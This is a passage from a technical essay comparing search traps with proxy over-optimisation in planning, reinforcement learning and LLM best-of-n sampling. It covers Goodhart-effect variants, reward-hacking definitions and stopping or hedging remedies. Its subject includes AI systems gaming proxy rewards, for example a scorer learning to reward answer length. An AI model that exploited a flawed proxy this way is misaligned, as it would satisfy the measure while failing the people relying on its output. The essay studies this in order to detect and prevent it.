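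The experiment is a weak test of the formula itself. Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, so they inferred each scorer's limit from the results that the limit was supposed to predict. They also did not find a width at which the process reward model stops helping. At a width of 4, each run on each subject already took about a week on one graphics processor.

They also looked at individual choices in the biology questions, where Mistral with perplexity scored 63.0 per cent at width 1 and 59.7 per cent at width 4. In 44 per cent of selections, the two best candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart, so small errors could determine which was chosen. In 25 cases where the wider search turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong solution consistently scored better than the right one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wider search usually returns a better-scoring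 solution whether or not it is correct.

### One correct candidate and independent errors

The formula compares average scores, but the search should be judged by how often it chooses correctly. With $\Delta/\sigma = 2.33$ and 16 candidates, the supposed limit, the correct candidate gets the highest score about 70 per cent of the time, whereas a random pick would find it 6 per cent of the time. If we use the actual bias instead of the approximation, the best wrong candidate's average score does not catch up with the correct one's until the pool has about 60 candidates.

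The assumption of a single correct candidate matters even more. Dalal and colleagues call it the hardest case for the search, and therefore regard their limit as cautious. But accuracy falls in their model because this assumption makes every added candidate wrong. Suppose instead that each new candidate has the same chance of being correct. A larger pool then contains more correct candidates, and errors inflate the highest score among them too. With Gaussian errors of equal size, a higher score always means a higher probability of being correct, so as the pool grows and the top score rises, the chosen candidate becomes more likely to be correct. Under these conditions, the bias of the maximum inflates the chosen candidate's score but doesn't make the choice worse.

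If Llama's loss is not due to chance, it therefore needs another explanation. Perplexity may systematically rank some wrong solutions above correct ones, for instance because the wrong ones are fluent. For those questions $\Delta$ is negative, and a wider search finds more of these wrong solutions.

Dalal and colleagues justify independent errors by noting that the model samples and scores each candidate separately. But the same scorer is used each time, and it is likely to make similar mistakes about similar texts. This correlation can help or harm. An error that all candidates share does not affect their ranking, so if the correlation between every pair of errors is 0.5, only half the variance affects the choice, and the limit for $\Delta/\sigma = 1$ rises from 2.6 to 3.7. But if only a group of similar wrong solutions shares a large positive error, they can push every correct solution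 out of the beam.

### Discarding the right path

A search that scores partial solutions makes such a choice at every step, and it cannot recover a path it has discarded. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove lower bounds on the risk of discarding every path that could still lead to the answer, and show how this risk accumulates. If the risk is 5 per cent at each step, a search over 20 steps keeps such a path only 36 per cent of the time. A wider beam lowers the risk at each step, because more wrong paths must outscore the right ones at once.

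Sampling more candidates also makes it more likely that at least one can lead to the answer, a benefit the single-candidate model leaves out. If one continuation in ten can lead to the answer, a sample of 4 contains no such continuation 66 per cent of the time, but a sample of 64 contains none only about once in 850 tries. Whether a larger search helps therefore depends on the language model as well as the scorer.

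*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling, in which a model writes complete solutions without guidance. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. On the easiest problems of the MATH benchmark, beam search guided by a process reward model had coverage 8.5 percentage points higher than independent sampling when each produced one solution, but 11.6 points lower when each produced 32. On the hardest problems, its coverage was 2.5 points higher with one solution and 37.8 points lower with 32.

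Coverage still rose as the search grew, but more slowly than under independent sampling, which keeps all its solutions. However, generating more candidates at each step while keeping only eight did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it. Yu and colleagues also traced the failures of searches guided by a model that estimates the chance of a correct final answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of these failures, the search had one or more usable partial solutions at some step and discarded them all.

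Whatever the coverage, a system must also choose which solution to submit. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured final-answer accuracy on 23 sets of mathematical problems. Sampling eight complete solutions and keeping the one with the best final score gave 72.7 per cent. Beam search reached 71.9 per cent and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2, with considerably more computation. A search that always extended the best-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree reached only 46.0 per cent. In a search that keeps a single path, raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 did not improve accuracy, which went from 71.6 to 71.2 per cent.

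The process reward model was less reliable early in a solution, just as distances between latent vectors were less reliable far from the goal. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search may have done comparatively well because Cinquin and colleagues' version used only the scores of finished solutions. The study covers one language model and one process reward model.

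### Values for unfamiliar states

The argument that a larger pool does no harm also assumes that the errors are equal in size. In reinforcement learning, this assumption is often false. An agent learns a value function, an estimate of the future reward from each state, mostly from the states it visits. A search that tries other actions relies on value estimates for states the agent has rarely seen.

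In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added a tree search to agents that already played Atari games at a superhuman level. The search used the game emulator, so it predicted every state and reward exactly. In many games the scores still dropped, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was worst when the search looked only one step ahead.

An example from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, shows why search can lead to a worse choice. The ball was falling and the best action was to move left. When the agent used the value function directly, that action ranked first. But the value function gave the state after moving left the lowest value of all the next states, so the agent moved right when it searched. The low value was realistic, because the agent was about to lose. The other states looked better because the agent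 had seldom visited them in training and overestimated their values. Across the game, using the value function directly and searching one step ahead led to the same action in only 18 per cent of states.

Hallak and colleagues model this with a small error, $\sigma_o$, for states that follow the agent's usual action and a larger one, $\sigma_e$, for the rest. The bias of the maximum then favours unfamiliar actions. With $A$ actions and a depth of $d$, roughly $A^{d-1}$ sequences begin with the usual action and $A^d$ begin with another, so the unfair advantage is about

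$$\sqrt{2\ln A}\,\big(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_e - \sigma_o),$$

multiplied by the discount $\gamma^d$. With four actions, a depth of three and $\sigma_e = 2\sigma_o$, it is about $2.9\,\sigma_o$ before discounting. Their remedy is to subtract this amount from every plan that starts with an unusual action, estimating the two errors from the search tree itself.

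With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth, and in several games they were more than double those of the agent without search. Hallak and colleagues attribute the benefit of depth partly to discounting, which shrinks the estimated part of a plan's value. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the expression above grows until a depth of about 50. In shallower trees, the exact rewards collected along the way are a more likely reason that depth helps.

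Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in agents that learn with search from the start. They tested TD-MPC2, which normally searches three steps ahead, and MR.Q, a similar method that normally does not search. Adding the same search to MR.Q lowered its score on 16 of 17 simulated control tasks, while TD-MPC2 did better with search than without it on 12 of them.

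The accuracy of the learned models does not explain the difference. On a task where a simulated dog has to run, MR.Q's model predicted both the next states and the value of plans more accurately than TD-MPC2's. Yet search lowered MR.Q's score on that task by 208 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 23.

Chang and colleagues trace the harm to training. Search chooses the agent's actions, but the value function is trained to evaluate a separate network that chooses actions without search. The agent never tries many of that network's choices, so training doesn't correct overestimates of their value. MR.Q's overestimates became much larger when the researchers added search. Search helped MR.Q on only one task, the one with the least overestimation.

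As a remedy, the new method, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate, both in training and during the search. An unfamiliar state then gets a high value only if all ten estimates are high. MRS.Q compares with the old method as follows (higher scores are better).

| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
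| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q also changes a few other settings, but the ensemble matters most. Going back to two value functions lowers performance by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. On the DeepMind tasks, the agent without search still does slightly better than MRS.Q and uses much less computation.

Chang and colleagues describe another failure, which can occur even with a perfect model and perfect values. Suppose only one of ten actions is right at each step, and any other leads to a state from which the agent can never collect a reward. The chance that 1,000 random plans include at least one that is entirely right is 63 per cent at a horizon of three steps, but about one in ten million at a horizon of ten. The longer search fails because it almost never samples the right plan. Sampling actions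 from a good policy reduces this problem, as does using a short horizon with a value function at the end.

### Keeping different candidates

A process reward model's mistakes about similar partial solutions are likely to be similar, so Joo and Klabjan change the selection step to keep a more varied set. Instead of the $m$ highest scores, their search keeps the set of $m$ candidates that maximises

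$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}},$$

where both sums run over the chosen set. Here $s_i$ is a candidate's score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between two candidates, from 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. If the scorer's errors vary smoothly between similar candidates, the second term is the largest total error that the set could have, with $B$ setting the overall size of the errors. The method therefore maximises the worst case, and Joo and Klabjan call it maximin search.

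Suppose the search can keep two of three candidates. Two score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.95. The third scores 0.80 and resembles neither. With $B = 0.3$, the similar pair gets $1.78 - 0.59 = 1.19$, while the best candidate and the third get $1.70 - 0.42 = 1.28$, so the search keeps the best and the third. With $B = 0.1$, it would keep the similar pair.

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search on four sets of mathematical problems, with two language models and two search sizes. They report average relative gains of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary beam search with the same process reward model, but the accuracies in their results table give smaller relative gains of about 3 to 28 per cent, or 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. Most of the relative gain comes from two competition sets of 30 problems each, where a few more correct answers can double a low score. Maximin search was best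 outright in ten of the 16 comparisons and tied for best in four.

The same results are evidence against a general rule that more search hurts. Ordinary beam search improved in all eight combinations of language model and problem set when the budget rose from 16 to 64 paths, though it often did worse than choosing among complete solutions.

### Larger budgets that help

In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that larger search budgets improved results with both exact and learned values. Their search looks for the point on an existing path where a new continuation seems likely to bring the largest improvement, then samples continuations from there. They prove that, in a deterministic environment with exact values, a larger budget never lowers the expected return. For each version of the search, they also checked 1,920 budget increases in small decision trees, and all of them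 raised the expected return.

With a learned value function on mathematical problems, the average return also rose with each increase in the search budget, although the return on individual problem sets did not always rise. Going from 0 to 15 extra search rounds raised the average return by 0.025 when only the learned values guided the search, and by 0.119 when the search could also check its answers. The sizes of these gains can't be compared with those in the exact-value test, which used different tasks, but returns improved less consistently with learned values than with exact ones.

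In a separate test on 902 problems, Lu and colleagues compared their search with independent sampling, taking a majority vote over the same number of solutions from each. With learned values, their search rose from 66.5 per cent correct with 8 solutions to 68.0 with 64, then fell to 67.9 with 128, a difference of one problem. Independent sampling rose from 65.5 to 66.9 per cent.

One likely reason for the better results is that the language model writes every new continuation in its usual way, so the value function mostly scores familiar kinds of text. The final choice also depends on a vote among many answers, not on the single highest score.

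Going back to revise earlier choices may help too. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies a search that repeatedly returns to earlier stages to image generation and multi-robot planning. An imperfect scorer guides the exploration, while the exact final reward defines the target. The search kept improving with more computation after methods that move in only one direction had stopped improving.

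## Goodhart's law and the difference between a trap and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation when more search makes results worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Exam results, for instance, are a fair guide to what students know until the stakes are high enough that students cheat.

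The rat at the wall would reach the exit if it optimised its substitute for the goal harder, so it is not a case of Goodhart's law, which concerns agents that optimise a substitute too hard. The two are similar in that the agent optimises a substitute and misses the goal.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds, which often occur together.

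In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Picking the best-scoring plan therefore selects partly for lucky noise, which is the bias of the maximum from the previous section. If true values and noise are Gaussian with the same spread, a plan that scores 2 points above average is about 1 point above average in true value. Selection does no harm with this kind of noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak if over-optimising the proxy is merely useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur. Long-tailed errors favour the strong form.

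The extremal kind arises when optimisation leads to states unlike those in which the proxy and the goal agreed. The proxy may be a simplification that works only in the ordinary range, or the relationship between proxy and goal may change beyond some point. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The Atari agents of the previous section had this problem when their search favoured unfamiliar states.

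In the causal kind, the agent's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose the rat's sensor measures the distance to a beacon at the exit, and the rat can drag the beacon towards itself. The reading falls, but the rat is no closer to the exit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scorer may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer does not make it better.

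The adversarial kind involves another agent with different aims. A route planner that avoids reported traffic jams works well until residents report false jams to keep cars off their street. Manheim and Garrabrant also put badly designed incentives in this category, such as the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them.

### Why a trap is a different failure

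The argument that the rat's failure is of another type has three steps.

1. The proxy is at its best at the goal and nowhere else. In the mazes of Champion and colleagues, the distance is zero only at the exit.
2. The agent stops where the proxy is not at its best. In the small grid, the rat stays at a distance of 2, although a cell with a distance of 0 is six moves away.
3. The agent therefore does badly even by the proxy, and an agent that fully optimised the proxy would reach the goal.

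The maze experiments support this conclusion. In maze B, more planning iterations were enough to free the rat, with the same proxy throughout.

Over-optimisation differs from a trap in that the reachable state with the best proxy value is not the goal. A better optimiser gets closer to that state, so beyond some point extra search leads the agent away from the goal.

The rat's trap also lacks the distinguishing feature of a Goodhart effect, because the rat's planning does not change how the proxy relates to the goal. Over the 16 open cells of the small grid, the correlation between the Manhattan distance and the true distance is 0.76, however hard the rat searches. The two distances disagree in the middle of the range, but both are zero at the goal. Over-optimisation would require them to disagree there, where the proxy is lowest. The inverted distance in TwoRoom is similar, since the cost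 is still zero at the goal image.

The second frozen lake is closer to over-optimisation, because a route that missed the frisbee could collect the most reward. Champion and colleagues point out that a large enough reward at the frisbee would lead the POMCP agent there, but it would cross a hole on the way and incur the penalty. Moving the proxy's optimum to the goal can therefore produce a route the designer did not want.

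### A maze with both failures

A small change to the rat's grid produces both failures. The grid now has 13 columns instead of 6, and a faulty sensor reads −1 instead of 12 at (12,0), the far end of the rat's row. The exit is still at (0,0) with a reading of 0, and the rat still starts behind the wall at (2,0). The planner compares all plans of a given length by the reading at their last cell and breaks ties in favour of the plan that gets there soonest.

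| Horizon | Where the rat ends up | Reading there | True distance to the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | (2,0), its starting cell | 2 | 6 |
| 5 to 9 | (0,0), the exit | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or more | (12,0), the faulty cell | −1 | 16 |

As the horizon grows, the reading improves each time the outcome changes, but the true distance first falls and then rises. The rat is trapped when the horizon is short and starts to over-optimise at a horizon of 10, because the faulty cell is ten moves from the start. A planner that adds up the readings over all steps switches to the faulty cell only at a horizon of 60, because the route there passes through many cells with high readings.

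You can't tell which failure to expect from the overall correlation between the reading and the true distance. In the long grid, the fault lowers this correlation from 0.91 to 0.72. That is close to the 0.76 in the small grid, where extra search can only help.

A trap can also hide a bad proxy. Suppose we move the exit in the small grid to (2,0), but the sensor still measures the distance to (0,0). A rat that starts at the right-hand end of the bottom row with a horizon of four or less walks to (2,0) and stays there, so its proxy appears good. With a horizon of five, it ends up on the other side of the wall instead of staying at the exit.

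### Are they really one failure?

One could object that the agent makes the same mistake in both cases, since it ends up at a cell where the proxy underestimates the true distance, by 4 at (2,0) and by 17 at the faulty cell. Neither failure would occur if the proxy equalled the true distance everywhere.

The objection gets stronger if we consider what the planner is optimising. For the planner that adds up all readings, standing still is the best six-step plan, so searching harder among six-step plans would not help. Discounting has the same effect. Suppose the planner minimises a sum in which each step adds the reading of the cell it leads to, with the weight on each reading shrinking by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. Standing still is then exactly optimal for every $\gamma$ below about 0.79. In these cases the trapped rat is following the optimal plan for its objective, even though that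 plan does not reach the goal.

This is correct, so the distinction depends on what counts as the proxy. Here the proxy is the score of a state, and the horizon is part of the search. Someone who counts the horizon as part of the proxy can describe a trap as another proxy whose optimum is in the wrong place.

The single description reflects that a better proxy fixes both failures, but it doesn't show whether to lengthen or shorten the search when no better proxy is available. A longer search gets the rat past the wall but also leads it to the faulty cell, and a shorter search prevents both. A proxy can also differ from the truth without causing a failure. For example, a heuristic equal to half the true distance still leads the rat out.

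### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation of why the true reward can rise and then fall as an agent optimises a proxy. They describe a policy $\pi$ by how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, counting later visits for less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

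The expected return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so it is a linear function of the counts. The counts of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the counts of deterministic policies. With two states and two actions, each policy has four counts, but constraints between them make the polytope a polygon.

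A reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which its return rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two rewards differ. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and potential-based shaping does not change it.

Suppose an agent starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

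Suppose the two rewards both have length 1 and are 30 degrees apart. The next table describes each face by the angle between the proxy and the direction pointing straight out of the face. The true reward and these outward directions lie on the same side of the proxy.

| Where the agent is moving | Proxy gained per unit moved | True reward gained per unit moved |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the polytope | 1.00 | 0.87 |
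| Along a face at 40 degrees | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Along a face at 20 degrees | 0.34 | −0.17 |

The true reward falls when the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle of the face. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit moved never increases along the path. Later faces therefore have smaller angles, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as optimisation continues.

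This picture contains no traps, because every local maximum of a linear function on a convex polytope is global. The agent can therefore keep improving the proxy until it reaches the policy that scores highest on it. The rat gets stuck because it compares short plans instead of whole policies over a long horizon.

### How often the true reward drops

Karwowski and colleagues control the strength of optimisation by adding a bonus for random behaviour to the proxy reward. With a very large bonus, the agent acts at random. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the agent comes to maximise the proxy. The critical pressure is the strength of optimisation beyond which the true reward starts to fall.

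They tested this in grid worlds, grids with a cliff, random environments and trees. For each true reward, they made proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of a random reward. The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. This figure counts drops of any size and depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, so it does not estimate how often proxies fail in practice. Drops tended to be larger when the angle between the true and proxy rewards was larger, with a correlation of 0.29.

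Short-sighted agents suffered slightly less from over-optimisation, although short sight causes the trap in the rat's grid. In a separate experiment that varied only the discount factor, the correlation between the discount factor and the size of the drop was 0.07. On the fitted line, the average drop grows from 0.3 per cent of the reward range at $\gamma = 0$ to 1.0 per cent at $\gamma = 1$.

### Stopping early

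The geometry also leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$. The agent should stop at policy $\pi_i$ as soon as

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|,$$

where $J_{R_1}$ is the proxy return and $\|R_1\|$ is the length of the proxy's direction within the polytope. The left side is the proxy gained per unit moved. In the example above, $\sin 30^\circ = 0.5$, so the agent continues along the face at 40 degrees, where it gains 0.64, and stops at the face at 20 degrees, where it would gain only 0.34.

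The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost an average of about 10 per cent of the true reward in random environments, 21 per cent in trees, 30 per cent in ordinary grid worlds and 44 per cent in grids with a cliff. This happens because the rule guards against a drop in every possible true reward within the angle $\theta$. If the true reward in the example tilted 30 degrees to the other side, it would rise by 0.77 per unit along the face where the agent stops.

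The designer must also know a bound on the angle, and if the bound is too small, the guarantee fails. Karwowski and colleagues suggest consulting a costly but more accurate source about the true reward whenever the stopping rule triggers, then continuing with a better proxy. They prove that this method reaches the optimal policy for the true reward if the source's error shrinks to zero, but they did not test it.

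### Proxies that are always safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, so a designer can optimise the proxy without a stopping rule.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it creates ties but never reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

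The robot chooses whether to clean each of three rooms, so it has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needs, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A particular proxy may still be hackable, because the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable one exists.

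If the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either rate all policies equally or rank them exactly as the true reward does. Geometrically, if two linear functions point in different directions, some small step increases one and decreases the other. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the present state and action.

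Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A proxy can be hackable without causing any harm. The definition also does not separate traps from over-optimisation. The rat's proxy is hackable even without the faulty cell, because it ranks staying at (2,0) above going to (2,2) and staying there, although (2,2) is two moves closer to the exit.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that separates a trap from over-optimisation. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the long grid, the reference policy can be a rat that wanders at random. In the long run this rat visits all cells equally often, so its average distance from the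 exit is 9.1 moves. Without the fault, the proxy's optimum is the exit, so the proxy is not hackable by this definition. The fault puts the optimum 16 moves from the exit, farther than the random rat's average, so the proxy is then hackable.

An imperfect transition model can reverse the ranking of policies just as an imperfect reward can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar negative result for models, and also gives a horizon within which reversals stay small. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities (measured as total variation distance), and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal in return that the designer will accept. The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is then safe up to

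$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, an error of 0.01 allows 11 steps and an error of 0.001 allows about 33. A designer who lengthens the horizon to escape a trap therefore also needs a more accurate model.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simple way to optimise a proxy without training. A language model writes $n$ answers, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how the true reward changes as $n$ grows.

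In their worked example, the proxy score $u$ is an answer's rank among all possible answers, from 0 to 1, and the true reward is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. The true reward thus rises with the score up to about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the very top. With the highest true reward set to 1, the average for best-of-n is

$$\frac{34\,n}{(n+12)(n+13)},$$

with the constant rounded.

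| Answers sampled | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

The true reward peaks at 12 or 13 answers, which give the same average. With 100 answers, most of the gain has gone.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. This is true only with a further condition. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy scores are in the lowest 30 per cent or between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average is then 0.31 when $n$ is 1, 0.09 when it is 10, 0.60 when it is 500 and almost 0 when it is 10,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at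 most once as the proxy score rises, as it does in the worked example.

### Hedging

Soft best-of-n relies less on the highest score than ordinary best-of-n does. It samples $n$ answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's proxy score. If $\beta$ is zero, all the answers are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With $\beta = 10$ and two answers that score 0.95 and 0.75, it picks the higher-scoring one 88 per cent of the time.

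Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. Their algorithm HedgeTune searches for the value of $n$ or $\beta$ at which a small increase no longer changes the average true reward. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, for example from human judges or from a stronger scorer that is too expensive to use routinely.

To test hedging, they generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and built a proxy that agreed with the true score except at the top, where it reversed the order. They defined true reward as the chance that the chosen summary beats a random one by at least 10 per cent. Under best-of-n, true reward rose and then fell. Even when the proxy misranked only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\beta$ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n, starting at about 50 answers.

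The proxy in this test was faulty by design. In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on the preferences of an established reward model, which they treated as the true reward. For some of the small models, a quarter of the labels in the training data were wrong. In some runs the true reward again rose and then fell, and a suitable $n$ or $\beta$ avoided the fall. In others, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, so the best choice was $\beta = 0$, which ignores the proxy.

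### A test for designers

A designer can find out which failure to expect by asking three questions.

1. Where is the proxy's optimum? In a small version of the task, a program can compute the best reachable state or policy. In a larger one, the designer can run the strongest available search and inspect the result. If the proxy score is excellent and the result is bad, the optimum is in the wrong place.
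2. Does the proxy rank nearby moves correctly? The designer can take pairs of neighbouring states whose true distance to the goal is known, and count how often the proxy puts the closer one first. The count should cover states far from the goal as well as close to it.
3. Does true success rise or fall with more search? The designer can vary the search budget on tasks with a known outcome and plot true success next to the proxy score.

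The answers for several cases are:

| Case | Proxy's optimum | Ranking of nearby moves | True success with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat behind the wall | At the exit | Wrong on the way over the wall | Rises |
| Latent distance in PointMaze-Medium | At the goal | Little better than chance far from the goal | Rises slowly |
| Long grid with the faulty cell | At the faulty cell | Wrong at the wall and next to the faulty cell | Rises, then falls |
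| Best-of-n example | At the top score, where the true reward is zero | Right up to the 92nd percentile, then reversed | Rises to 12 answers, then falls from 14 |

If success falls with more search even though the proxy's optimum is at the goal, the search itself may be the cause. For example, it may discard the right path early or rely on value estimates for unfamiliar states.

The third question can mislead a designer who tests too small a range. In the long grid, success rises from 0 to 100 per cent at a horizon of five and stays there up to nine, exactly as it would if the longer horizon had fixed a trap. Only the location of the proxy's optimum gives any warning of what happens at a horizon of ten.
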